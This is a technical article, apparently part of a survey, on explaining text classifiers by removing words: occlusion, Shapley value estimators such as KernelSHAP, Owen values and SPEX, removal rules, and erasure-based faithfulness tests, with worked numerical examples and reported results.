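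*Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) uses a language model to replace the words around a phrase instead of the phrase itself. To score "very" in "The film is very interesting", the method, called sampling and occlusion, samples new neighbouring words, measures how much the score drops in each version when a padding token replaces "very", and averages the drops. In the experiments, Jin and colleagues resampled ten neighbouring words 20 times. The method still produces strange inputs because it inserts a padding token.

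Sampling and occlusion aims to measure a phrase independently of its context. In a review that calls a film "not interesting", ordinary occlusion gives "interesting" a negative value, because the review becomes less negative without it. Sampling and occlusion instead averages over many contexts, most of which presumably lack the "not". Similarly, its value for "hurt" in the message above would describe what "hurt" usually does to the threat score. That may interest a developer, but it is less relevant to someone who asks why this message got 0.04.

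Jin and colleagues compared word scores for a BERT sentiment classifier with the weights of a simple model that ignores word order. The correlation was 0.63 for the sampling-and-occlusion method and 0.22 for ordinary occlusion. Since the simple model is a different classifier, these correlations are better evidence about which words generally signal sentiment than about what BERT relied on in a particular review.

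### Marginal and conditional value functions

The same choice arises for every coalition in a Shapley value, usually with many words missing at once. Let $x_S$ be the words in the coalition and let $\bar{S}$ be the positions of the missing words. Two definitions of the value function are common:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = E\left[f(x_S, X'_{\bar{S}})\right], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

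The marginal value function draws replacements $X'$ from the data without regard to the remaining words. A fixed placeholder is the special case with one possible replacement. The conditional value function draws replacements that fit the remaining words, as input marginalization does for a single removed word. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two functions agree only if the features are independent, which words in a sentence never are.

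The marginal version's drawback is that it queries the model on off-distribution inputs, which are unlike its training data. A random draw might turn "I would never hurt you" into "I of never hurt film". Kim and colleagues filled gaps according to how often each word occurs in the training data, regardless of context, and judged the resulting attributions misleading.

The conditional version avoids such strings but can give credit to words that the classifier ignores. Suppose a classifier for political news scores a text 1 if it contains the word "minister" and 0 otherwise. The text is "prime minister". When only "prime" remains, a language model fills the gap with "minister" 80% of the time, so the value is 0.8. When both words are missing, "minister" is so unlikely that the value is close to 0.

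| Coalition | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| Neither word | 0 | 0 |
| "prime" | 0 | 0.8 |
| "minister" | 1 | 1 |
| Both words | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of "prime"** | **0** | **0.4** |
| **Shapley value of "minister"** | **1** | **0.6** |

The 0.4 for "prime" does not violate the null player property, because "prime" raises the conditional value function from 0 to 0.8 by making "minister" likely. But the 0.4 does not describe the classifier's behavior, since "prime" never changes the classifier's score.

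Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) report in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* that some researchers consider this an advantage and others, including Sundararajan and Najmi, consider it a flaw. An auditor might welcome it if, for instance, a classifier ignores the name of an ethnic group but penalises spellings that mostly occur alongside the name. It looks like a flaw under Shanklin and colleagues' definition of faithfulness, which concerns the model's behaviour for a particular input.

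Conditional values are also hard to estimate. The simplest way is to find other examples in the data that share the remaining features and average the model's outputs for them. Yeh and colleagues explain why this fails when feature values are unique to one example, as is common with continuous numbers. Any non-empty coalition then matches only the original example, so its value equals the original score. The first feature restored gets all the credit, and because each feature comes first equally often, they all get the same Shapley value. Similarly, a misspelling that occurs in only one message identifies that message, so it would get all the remaining credit when restored.

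Frye and colleagues proposed training a second network to predict the model's output from incomplete inputs. Yeh and colleagues proved that the network with the lowest possible training error would reproduce the lookup method exactly, including its flaws, although limits on the network's flexibility can prevent this. The remaining option is to sample replacements, which Yeh and colleagues estimate takes 10 to 100 queries per coalition.

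Sampling replacements for removed words is easier than sampling missing values in most tables, because good language models already exist. It gets harder when most of the words are missing. If only "I" and "you" remain, the language model generates practically a new message, and the classifier's average score depends on what people tend to write between those two words. A corpus of hostile messages would give a different average from a corpus of friendly ones.

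Yeh and colleagues propose, as a compromise, a value function that depends on both the model's output and the input's probability. It gives up some of the usual axioms to satisfy others. They also point out that off-distribution queries leave such explanations open to deliberate manipulation.

### How words differ from columns and pixels

Researchers developed and tested many of these ideas on tables and images, where removal is a different operation.

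| | Table column | Image region | Word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Fixed by the column | Partly set by the surroundings | Largely set by the other words |
| Natural replacements | Values from the same column | Blur, average colour or generated content | Other words, with no average |
| Small changes | Possible for numbers | Possible | Impossible |
| Redundancy | Some columns overlap | Neighbouring pixels are similar | Uneven, as some words are easy to guess |
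| After removal | Same columns | Same dimensions | A shorter text or one with a gap |

A column for annual income means the same thing in every row, so one can average its attributions over thousands of rows, or plot them against income to see whether higher incomes raise the score. The fourth word of a message has no such fixed meaning. One can average the attributions for "kill" over all messages that contain it, but this combines "kill the process" with actual threats.

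A column also has a measurable distribution. The average income in a dataset is a plausible income for an applicant, so replacing an applicant's income with it gives a clear comparison with a typical applicant. The additive model, which Kumar and colleagues accept as a good case for Shapley values, relies on such averages. Words have no such average. One can average the vectors that represent "never" and "gladly", but the result does not correspond to any word.

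Images have no fixed columns, but they change gradually. A slightly blurred face is still a face, and nearby pixels often contain enough information to fill a small hole convincingly. Explanations of image classifiers usually work with regions instead of single pixels, as Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues note in *Explainable AI for Text Classification* (2024). Covering a small patch rarely reverses what a picture shows, whereas deleting "never" from a message reverses its meaning. Text is also redundant, since BERT could guess half or more of the missing words. But a language model that correctly guesses "never" in one message will guess it wrongly in an otherwise identical message that says "gladly", and a threat classifier most needs to tell those two messages apart.

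The algebra of Shapley values applies unchanged to text, but the conditions that make the values easy to interpret do not hold. The marginal and conditional versions would agree if features were independent, but the words in a meaningful sentence depend on one another.

Experimental findings about images do not reliably transfer to text. Pham and colleagues say the idea that deleting a word makes attributions wrong came from research on images, where crude replacements had made attributions unstable and less accurate. But they found no benefit from using realistic replacements for single words.

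### How classifiers handle incomplete texts

The problem depends heavily on how many words are missing. Pham and colleagues measured the accuracy of BERT classifiers on three kinds of text, and found these drops in percentage points:

| Change to the text | Movie reviews | Sentence pairs | Reading comprehension |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| One token deleted | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| One token replaced by BERT | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
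| About half the tokens deleted | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

Occlusion deletes one word at a time, so it stays in the range where the classifiers still worked nearly as well as before. The Shapley value of a word in a 20-word message puts half of its weight on texts that lack at least ten of the other 19 words.

The large drops in the bottom row do not prove that the classifiers behaved strangely, because half of the information was gone and people would also make more mistakes on such texts. Showing a fault requires separating the effect of losing information from the effect of giving the model an unfamiliar input.

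Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, try to measure that reaction. Missingness bias is a systematic shift in a model's predictions that occurs when features are missing. In one of their examples, a network correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, it switched to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on incomplete inputs, $Q$, and on complete ones, $P$:

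$$D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_{c} Q(c) \ln \frac{Q(c)}{P(c)}$$

The bias measure is zero if the class frequencies stay the same. The language experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, on medical exam questions, with a placeholder string for each missing word. Even after further training on incomplete questions, a bias of 0.15 to 0.17 remained. The same kind of training left a bias of less than 0.03 for images and less than 0.01 for tables. This suggests that missing words are harder for models to adapt to than missing pixels or columns, although the experiments also differed in the kind of model and task.

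In content moderation, this measure would count some correct behaviour as bias. A classifier might flag half of all messages, each because of a single insult. Removing half the words at random would delete about half of the insults, so a perfect classifier would then flag only about 25% of the messages. The measure would give it a bias of 0.13.

Sridhar and colleagues also propose MCal, a remedy that takes little compute. It leaves the model unchanged and applies a linear correction to its logits, fitted so that the prediction for an incomplete input matches the prediction for the complete one. The correction reduced the bias in all three domains and often did better than retraining the model. It worked best with a separate correction for each proportion of missing features, since the bias depends strongly on that proportion. Much of the distortion may therefore be a general bias towards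 certain classes, which one can subtract.

It is less clear that attributions should use the corrected scores. The correction aims to preserve the original label even when the decisive word is missing, but an attribution is supposed to measure how much the score drops without that word. A linear correction can't restore the lost word, so the harm is probably limited. But Sridhar and colleagues report that accuracy improved even on complete inputs, so the corrected model must sometimes disagree with the original. An attribution for the corrected model may therefore not explain the classifier that made the decision.

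For occlusion, plain deletion seems the best default. Users can send the shortened message, the classifier usually still works on it, and no second model influences the result. No removal rule works as well for Shapley values, but computing them with two different rules would at least show which words' scores depend on the rule.

### Table rows written as text

The contrast between tables and text is less sharp when a language model classifies a table. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) wrote rows of financial data as prompts listing each column's name and value, and asked four small language models released in 2024 for a probability. The three datasets covered company bankruptcies, loan repayments and the expiry of financial licences.

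To compute Shapley values, they treated each column as a unit and replaced each removed value with values from five typical rows, so the prompt stayed grammatical and every number stayed next to its label. In this respect the language model was as easy to explain as an ordinary table classifier, because the input had fixed columns with known distributions. This took about 440 queries per row, or about 1.3 million in total for 250 rows of each dataset and all four models.

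They then asked each model whether a column's effect on the classification would be positive, neutral or negative, and compared the answer with the direction of the Shapley values. When the models also had to give a reason, average agreement ranged from 29% for Qwen-2.5-7B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B, compared with 33% for guessing. AlMarri and colleagues conclude that the models are poorly aware of how they make predictions. They suspect the answers come from associations with column names such as "profit", and suggest replacing the names with neutral labels to reduce the effect.

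That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the experiment. The question was about a column's impact on the task, so a model could answer correctly about bankruptcies in general while using the column differently in its own predictions. The comparison also assumes that the Shapley values are right, but AlMarri and colleagues acknowledge that the values may change with the choice of typical rows, which they did not vary.

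AlMarri and colleagues also compared the language models with LightGBM, a standard method for tables, which they trained on the data. The Shapley values agreed in direction for only 55% to 60% of the columns on average, and the rankings of the columns were nearly unrelated or slightly opposed. Both sets of values could still be faithful, since two classifiers can use the same data differently. The language models were also poor classifiers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, their average scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.64, and two scored below 0.44 on the licence data, although AlMarri and colleagues describe the results as consistently above chance.

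Perturbing tabular data can also produce off-distribution inputs. The licence data include each employee's longest, average and shortest time in a job. Replacing only the longest time with a value from a typical row may produce a prompt about someone whose average job lasted longer than her longest one. This is impossible, even though the sentence is grammatical and each number is plausible by itself.

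## Choosing the units and estimating Shapley values

A removal rule turns any coalition into a text that the classifier can score. The remaining choices are what counts as a unit and, for Shapley values, which of the enormous number of coalitions to score.

### Tokens, words and sentences

A unit can be a token, a word, a phrase, a sentence or a paragraph, since a perturbation-based method only needs to switch each unit on and off. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a blog post on explaining language models, uses the example "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which a tokenizer splits into eight tokens, including "Kr", "usty", "Kr" and "ab". An attribution score for "usty" means little to a reader, and deleting "usty" misspells the name instead of removing it.

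Mosca and colleagues consider even single words too restrictive and recommend scoring longer pieces of text as well. HEDGE, one of the methods they review, starts with the whole text, repeatedly splits it where the interactions are weakest, and scores every piece along the way.

A common shortcut is to score the tokens and add up the scores within each word. These sums can differ from the values computed with words as the units. Suppose a guard model scores a prompt 0.90 if "build" and "detonator" both appear in full, and 0 otherwise. The tokenizer splits "detonator" into "deton" and "ator".

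| Method | "build" | "detonator" |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| Shapley values, words as units | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Shapley values, tokens summed into words | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Occlusion, words as units | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion, tokens summed into words | 0.90 | 1.80 |

With words as units, the two words share the 0.90 equally. With tokens as units, "detonator" gets two of three equal shares. If the tokenizer had split "detonator" into four pieces, its total would be 0.72 and "build" would get 0.18, although both words are equally necessary. Tokenizers tend to split rare words and misspellings into more pieces, so summed scores can exaggerate their importance.

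A word's Shapley value can differ from the sum of its tokens' Shapley values because of interactions between words. The sum counts interactions among the word's own tokens in full. Summed occlusion values count even interactions within a word several times. It is therefore better to compute word scores by removing whole words, which also takes fewer queries. For a long text, one can score the sentences first and then the words in the sentences that matter.

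### The cost of exact values

The $n + 1$ queries for occlusion remain affordable for long texts, but the $2^n$ for exact Shapley values do not:

| Text | Units | Occlusion | Exact Shapley values |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 20-word message | 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 |
| 300-token response, by token | 300 | 301 | about $2 \times 10^{90}$ |
| The same response, as 15 sentences | 15 | 16 | 32,768 |

At a thousand queries per second, computing exact Shapley values for the 20-word message would take about 17 minutes. For the 300 tokens, it would take far longer than the age of the universe, so their values can only be estimated.

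### Sampling random orders

Permutation sampling estimates Shapley values from a random sample of orders instead of all of them. For each sampled order, it restores the units one at a time and queries the classifier after each step. It then averages each unit's changes in score across the orders. The estimates satisfy efficiency even after a single order.

If a unit's change varies between orders with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, its average over $m$ orders has a standard error of

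$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}$$

If a token's marginal contribution has a standard deviation of 0.2 across random orders, averaging over 100 orders gives a standard error of 0.02, so the estimate will usually be within 0.04 of the true Shapley value. For a 300-token response, this takes up to 30,000 queries to the classifier, one per token in each order.

That is accurate enough for a token with a value of 0.45. But if a total of 0.90 were spread evenly over 300 tokens, each would get 0.003, far less than the error. Reducing the standard error to 0.002 would take 10,000 orders and about three million queries. The sampled changes can also be used to estimate $\sigma$, so software can report the error without extra queries.

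### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced KernelSHAP, which estimates all the values together by fitting an additive function to the classifier's scores:

1. Query the empty text and the full message.
2. Draw random coalitions with probabilities proportional to the weight below, and query each one.
3. Find the numbers $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$ that minimise the average squared difference between $v(S)$ and $v(\varnothing) + \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i$, on the condition that they add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.

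The weight of a coalition depends only on its size:

$$\pi(S) = \frac{n - 1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n - |S|)}$$

The Shapley kernel gives infinite weight to the empty text and the full message, so the fit must match the classifier's scores on both exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that fitting all the coalitions with these weights gives the Shapley values.

The earlier message with two insults is small enough to check by hand. Either insult alone raises the score by 0.85, and the two attributions must add up to 0.90. The closest fit is 0.45 each, as before.

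The weights favour very small and very large coalitions. In a 20-word message, about 30% of the draws contain only one word or leave out only one, and fewer than 3% contain exactly ten. About 15% of the queries are therefore single words, which are not typical inputs for a message classifier.

Lundberg and Lee gave no rule for how many coalitions to draw. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, ran the method 250 times on one prediction from census data and found that nearly all of the error was random variation between runs rather than systematic bias. They also built a provably unbiased version, but it varied more, so they recommend the original. Their main improvement is to draw each coalition together with its complement, so that every word is present in exactly one text of each pair. This made the estimates converge considerably faster. They also show how to estimate the remaining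 error, so that sampling can stop when it is small enough.

### Differences between runs

In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) examined how much this random variation matters for text. They explained the decisions of BERT classifiers on 500 restaurant reviews and 500 sentence pairs, using five random seeds. They then measured the correlation between token rankings from different runs, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

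| Estimator | Rank correlation, reviews | Top-five tokens in common, reviews | Seconds per review | Rank correlation, sentence pairs |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| KernelSHAP, 25 coalitions | 0.04 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.06 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 coalitions | 0.16 | 1.1 | 3 | 0.24 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 coalitions | 0.37 | 2.5 | 33 | 0.52 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 coalitions | 0.63 | 3.7 | 123 | 0.76 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.4 | 184 | 0.75 |

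With 200 coalitions, a common setting at the time, two explanations of the same review shared only about one of their top five tokens. A moderator who ran the tool twice would have seen different reasons for the same decision. The rank correlations probably overstate the problem somewhat because they also count reordering among tokens that hardly matter, but the top-five column doesn't have this weakness.

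Rankings were less stable for longer texts. They could also be unstable when the average error was small: with 25 coalitions, the mean squared difference between runs rounded to zero, but the rankings were almost unrelated. The table does not show which estimator is more efficient, because the 25 orders also took the longest.

These classifiers are old, and newer ones have the same problem, because the number of queries needed depends on the length of the text and on how much each unit's effect varies with its context. Each query to a larger model also takes more compute.

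Yang and colleagues trained a second BERT network to predict the attributions from the text alone, using estimates from 25 random orders as training targets. The trained estimator takes less than 50 milliseconds per text, up to 60 times faster than KernelSHAP with 200 coalitions, and always gives the same answer for the same text. Its rank correlation with the 25-order estimates was 0.61 for reviews and 0.42 for sentence pairs, compared with 0.24 and 0.35 for KernelSHAP with 200 coalitions. However, estimates from three random orders reached 0.60 and 0.47, so the estimator's gain in accuracy is modest and its main advantage is speed.

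The estimator also requires a lot of computation before it can be used. Good performance on reviews took about 5,000 training examples, which would take more than ten days to produce on one processor at 184 seconds each. And because the estimator never queries the classifier about the message it is explaining, it can only reproduce patterns from its training examples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss rare words, and suggest correcting its output with a few random orders. A developer looking for an unexpected cue should be wary of the uncorrected output.

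### Owen values and the partition explainer

The SHAP library also offers the partition explainer, which uses fewer queries by restricting the orders in which units return to the text. It builds a tree by splitting the text in two, then splitting each part again, down to single tokens. It averages only over orders in which the units of each part return consecutively. The results are called Owen values.

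The calculation first divides the total credit between the two halves of the text, treating each half as one unit. It then divides each half's credit between its own two parts, once with the other half present and once with it absent, and averages the results. Each further level doubles both the number of parts and the number of contexts in which to test each part. The number of model queries therefore grows with the square of the number of units when the tree of splits is balanced, according to *Exact explainer*, a page of SHAP's documentation. That means roughly 400 queries for 20 words and 90,000 for 300 tokens.

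In the detonator example, the Owen values depend on the tree:

| Grouping | "build" | "deton" | "ator" |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| None (Shapley values) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| "build" / "deton" + "ator" | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| "build" + "deton" / "ator" | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.45 |

When the tree keeps "detonator" together, its two tokens add up to 0.45, the same as the Shapley value computed on words, but if it splits the word, "ator" gets twice as much as "build". Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) stress this dependence on the grouping for images in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*. For text, a report of Owen values should at least state how the software built the tree.

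Owen values equal Shapley values if no interaction involves more than two units, because both methods then split each interaction equally between its two units. Linear models, the case that SHAP's documentation mentions, have no interactions. With larger interactions, the two values usually differ, and more queries will not remove the difference.

With a limited number of queries, the explainer may stop before it reaches single tokens. According to the SHAP tutorial *Partition explainer*, it then often assigns credit to a whole group of tokens, which works well for text because the group is a continuous passage. However, equal values for every word in a phrase are not evidence that the words matter equally.

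### Sparse interactions in long texts

Two methods from 2025 assume that only a few of the possible interactions matter. They write the value function as a sum over all sets of units $T$:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|T \cap S|}\, F(T)$$

The Fourier transform of the classifier's score over $n$ units has a coefficient $F(T)$ for each subset $T$ of the units. This coefficient measures how much the score depends on whether an even or odd number of the units in $T$ are present. There are $2^n$ coefficients, but if nearly all of them are close to zero, finding the rest takes far fewer than $2^n$ queries.

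*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) chooses the coalitions with an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages sent over noisy channels. The pattern of changes in the score then reveals which units interact. The method handles about 1,000 units, whereas earlier methods for interactions were limited to around 20. But it still needs about 20,000 queries for 100 units.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces this roughly tenfold. They observed that when several words interact strongly, smaller groups of the same words usually do too. Their method queries the model on random coalitions and fits a set of small decision trees to the scores, since such trees are good at finding interactions that build on smaller ones. It then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest. About 200 were enough in their tests. The experiments used $2n \log_2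 n$ to $8n \log_2 n$ coalitions, or about 5,000 to 20,000 for 300 tokens.

The Shapley values then follow without further queries:

$$\phi_i = -2 \sum_{T \ni i,\ |T| \text{ odd}} \frac{F(T)}{|T|}$$

For the two insults, the coefficient of each single insult is −0.225, which again gives 0.45.

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to examine a mistake by GPT-4o mini. The model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time when given a trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. SHAP gave the most negative values to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction between both occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. The interaction is a more useful clue than the single-word scores, although it does not prove this explanation.

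To test their method, Butler and colleagues predicted the model's scores for new random coalitions. They measured accuracy with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average score. ProxySPEX did about 15% to 25% better than LASSO, a regression that gives each unit a single number. But a random coalition lacks about half the words, so this test gives little evidence of how well the method predicts the effect of deleting one word from a real message. SPEX can also fail if many interactions matter, and ProxySPEX's decision trees do worse if large interactions occur without smaller ones.

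### Classifiers with random outputs

A language model that samples its output may label the same text "safe" on one run and "unsafe" on the next, so a coalition may not have a single score. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, examine how this affects the properties of Shapley values.

Efficiency can fail if the software queries the model again each time a coalition comes up, because its scores may differ between queries and not cancel out in the sum. Reusing the first score for each coalition restores efficiency. It also reduces the number of queries from about $n2^n$ to $2^n$, or from 10,240 to 1,024 for ten units.

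Symmetry and the null player property hold only conditional on the stored scores. A word gets zero if adding it never changes those scores, but with random outputs they may change even if the model ignores the word. Suppose a model labels a one-word message "unsafe" 30% of the time whatever the word is, and does the same with an empty text. If "unsafe" counts as 1 and "safe" as 0, the two stored labels will differ in 42% of runs, and the word will get a value of +1 or −1 in those runs. The attribution adds up correctly in every run, even though it is pure noise. Naudot and colleagues warn that stored scores can make a model look less random than it is.

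Averaging repeated answers reduces the noise, but 100 answers per coalition would still leave a standard error of about 0.05 in this example. If the logits are available, the probability of "unsafe" can be computed from a single query without this noise. As *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* points out, some commercial models do not provide logits, or provide them only for the most likely tokens.

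Naudot and colleagues also tried a method that needs fewer queries on gpt-4.1-mini, which they asked to name a disease from four to ten symptoms. The method computes Shapley values within each group of three neighbouring symptoms while keeping all the others, then averages over the groups. Its agreement with the full Shapley values varied less than occlusion's but more than that of Shapley values from stored scores. The full values were an imperfect standard because they came from repeated random queries. The method lacks the efficiency and symmetry properties of Shapley values, but it would need fewer than 2,400 queries for 300 tokens, each with at most three tokens removed.

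### Accurate estimates of misleading values

More queries reduce the error in an estimated Shapley value, but they cannot help if the exact value gives the wrong impression of the classifier. Suppose a message contains three insults and the classifier scores it 1 if at least one is present and 0 otherwise. The exact Shapley values are 1/3 each. Someone who reads them as additive effects would predict a score of 1/3 for a message with one insult, but the classifier gives it 1. Over all eight coalitions, these predictions have an $R^2$ of −0.90, which is worse than predicting the average every time, even though there is no estimation error. So the negative $R^2$ that Butler and colleagues note for SHAP in the SPEX experiments does not show that its estimates of the Shapley values were poor.

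The value function can mislead in the same way. Sarpong and Commey treat KernelSHAP's sampling error separately from its dependence on the value function. In the "prime minister" example, conditional values give "prime" a Shapley value of 0.4 even though the classifier ignores the word, and a larger sample would only bring the estimate closer to 0.4.

Rerunning an estimator with a different seed reveals sampling error, but not whether the Shapley value itself is misleading, because every run would converge on the same number. Detecting a misleading value requires comparing the attribution with how the classifier's output changes when the text changes.

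## Testing faithfulness by deleting the highlighted words

An erasure test checks an attribution by deleting the highest-scored words, or keeping only those words, and measuring how the classifier's output changes. If the classifier relied on them, its score should fall when they are deleted and stay about the same when only they remain. The tests need no human labels, and most need only query access to the classifier.

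### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues introduced the two most common erasure tests in 2020. Both start from a rationale $R$, such as the two words with the highest scores:

$$\text{comp}(R) = v(N) - v(N \setminus R), \qquad \text{suff}(R) = v(N) - v(R)$$

Here $v$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the category it chose for the original message. Comprehensiveness is the drop in $v$ after deleting the rationale, and a higher value counts as more faithful. Sufficiency is the drop in $v$ after deleting everything except the rationale, and a lower value counts as more faithful.

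The earlier message with two redundant insults scores 0.05 with neither insult, 0.90 with either one alone and 0.95 with both. No other word affects the score.

| Rationale | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| A | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A and B | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| A neutral word | 0.00 | 0.90 |

The rationale "A" scores 0.05 on both tests, which is poor for comprehensiveness but good for sufficiency. Both results are correct, because A is enough to get the message flagged, but the message would also be flagged without it.

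Sufficiency can also be negative. The guard model in the other example gave "How do I kill this process?" a 0.90 probability of being safe. If the rationale is "process", deleting it lowers that probability to 0.15, so comprehensiveness is 0.75. Keeping only "process" raises the probability to 0.95, so sufficiency is −0.05.

### Testing a whole ranking

A rationale that contained the entire message would have perfect sufficiency and usually high comprehensiveness, so it is only fair to compare rationales of the same length. Any single length is arbitrary, and researchers therefore tend to average over several. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) removes the words one at a time, in an order $r_1, \dots, r_n$, and averages the drops:

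$$\text{AOPC}(r) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \left[ v(N) - v(N \setminus \{r_1, \dots, r_k\}) \right]$$

This is the version in Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*. They call the result comprehensiveness if the removal starts with the highest-scored word, and sufficiency if it starts with the lowest-scored one. Suppose the message consists of the two insults and eight neutral words:

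| Ranking of the words | AOPC, highest first | AOPC, lowest first |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| Both insults at the top | 0.815 | 0.095 |
| A at the top, B at the bottom | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Both insults at the bottom | 0.095 | 0.815 |

The ranking that highlights only insult A scores almost as badly on comprehensiveness as the one that highlights neither insult, but almost as well on sufficiency as the one that highlights both.

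Other papers average scores over fixed shares of the text. DeYoung and colleagues used the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same shares.

### Testing the sizes of the numbers

AOPC uses only the order of the words, so an attribution could double every number without changing its result. Infidelity, which Yeh and four other colleagues proposed in 2019, tests the numbers themselves. The tester draws a random set of words $D$, deletes it, and compares the actual drop with the sum of the attributions for those words. For deletions, the formula in Shanklin and colleagues becomes

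$$\text{infidelity}(\phi) = E_D\left[ \left( \sum_{i \in D} \phi_i - \left[ v(N) - v(N \setminus D) \right] \right)^2 \right]$$

Lower is better, and zero means that the attribution predicted every drop exactly. The result depends on which deletions the tester draws. For the two insults, the occlusion values are 0.05 each and the Shapley values are 0.45 each:

| Deletions in the test | Infidelity of occlusion | Infidelity of Shapley values |
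|---|:---:|:---:|
| A alone or B alone | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| A alone, B alone or both | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Occlusion gets a better infidelity score than Shapley values if each deletion removes only one word, but a worse one if a third of the deletions remove both insults. The score therefore means little unless the paper also describes the deletions.

### Results for text classifiers

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) made an early broad comparison in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. They used three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, rating the sentiment of movie reviews, and rating the sentiment of tweets. For each task, they trained BERT and two older types of network five times each. They compared occlusion, sampled Shapley values and LIME with three gradient methods and with random scores.

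The paper tested faithfulness by masking from 0% to 100% of the words in steps of 10%, starting with the highest-scored, and summarising the resulting loss of performance as an area under a curve. Gradient methods did best. The paper concludes that occlusion, Shapley sampling and LIME are considerably less faithful and slower.

The paper's main table has often less to do with faithfulness than that conclusion suggests, because it averages five properties. Besides faithfulness, they are agreement with the words that people marked, how well the attributions predict the classifier's confidence, and two kinds of consistency. These are the averages for BERT, where higher is better:

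| Method | Sentence pairs | Movie reviews | Tweets |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Random scores | 0.201 | 0.517 | 0.185 |
| Occlusion | 0.523 | 0.323 | 0.556 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.479 | 0.481 | 0.667 |
| LIME | 0.809 | 0.604 | 0.553 |
| Gradient × input, mean | 0.364 | 0.432 | 0.307 |
| Gradient × input, norm | 0.796 | 0.676 | 0.754 |

The last two rows use the same gradient method, which produces one number for each dimension of a word's vector. The rows differ only in whether the researchers took the mean of those numbers or the length of the vector they form. That choice changes the result by more than most of the gaps between methods, so the table doesn't show that gradient methods in general are best. Random scores also beat occlusion and Shapley sampling on movie reviews. The reviews averaged 835 tokens, and sampling error may partly explain the Shapley result.

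The faithfulness test also has a weakness, because it measured performance against the correct labels, whereas comprehensiveness uses the score for the class the classifier predicted. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags a harmless message because it contains "gay". Masking "gay" could correct the mistake and raise performance, so a method would lose points for correctly identifying the word as the cause.

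These classifiers are now of historical interest. More recent measurements come from Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, who tested LIME and KernelSHAP on five language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They used eight datasets, 200 texts from each, and averaged over three random seeds. Each score averages over rationales containing up to half of the tokens. The LIME results for the unmodified models on two of the datasets were:

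| Model | Comprehensiveness, yes/no questions | Sufficiency, yes/no questions | Comprehensiveness, sentiment | Sufficiency, sentiment |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.282 | 0.092 | 0.108 | 0.052 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.384 | 0.127 | 0.105 | 0.097 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.344 | 0.145 | 0.110 | 0.126 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.476 | 0.248 | 0.391 | 0.350 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.603 | 0.211 | 0.354 | 0.367 |

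By comprehensiveness, LIME is most faithful for the two Qwen models on both datasets. By sufficiency, it is least faithful for them.

The study mainly examined pruning, which reduces the computation a model needs by removing parts of it. Tropeano and colleagues removed up to 16 attention layers and found that explanations often became less faithful even when accuracy held steady. In the most striking case, removing one layer from Llama-3 changed its accuracy on the yes/no questions from 0.821 to 0.820, but comprehensiveness fell from 0.384 to 0.088 and sufficiency rose from 0.127 to 0.349. With four layers removed, both scores were close to their original values.

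Other results fit the conclusion less well. Removing 16 layers from Mistral worsened its comprehensiveness on the same questions from 0.344 to −0.003 but improved its sufficiency, where lower is better, from 0.145 to 0.053. Removing 16 layers from Llama-3 raised its comprehensiveness on tweets from 0.016 to 0.272, while its accuracy fell from 0.520 to 0.350. Tropeano and colleagues point out that pruning also makes the models less confident, and that lower confidence by itself tends to reduce both scores. If a model gives its prediction a probability of 0.6, deleting words can lower that probability by at most 0.6, however good the explanation is.

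### Comparing one model with another

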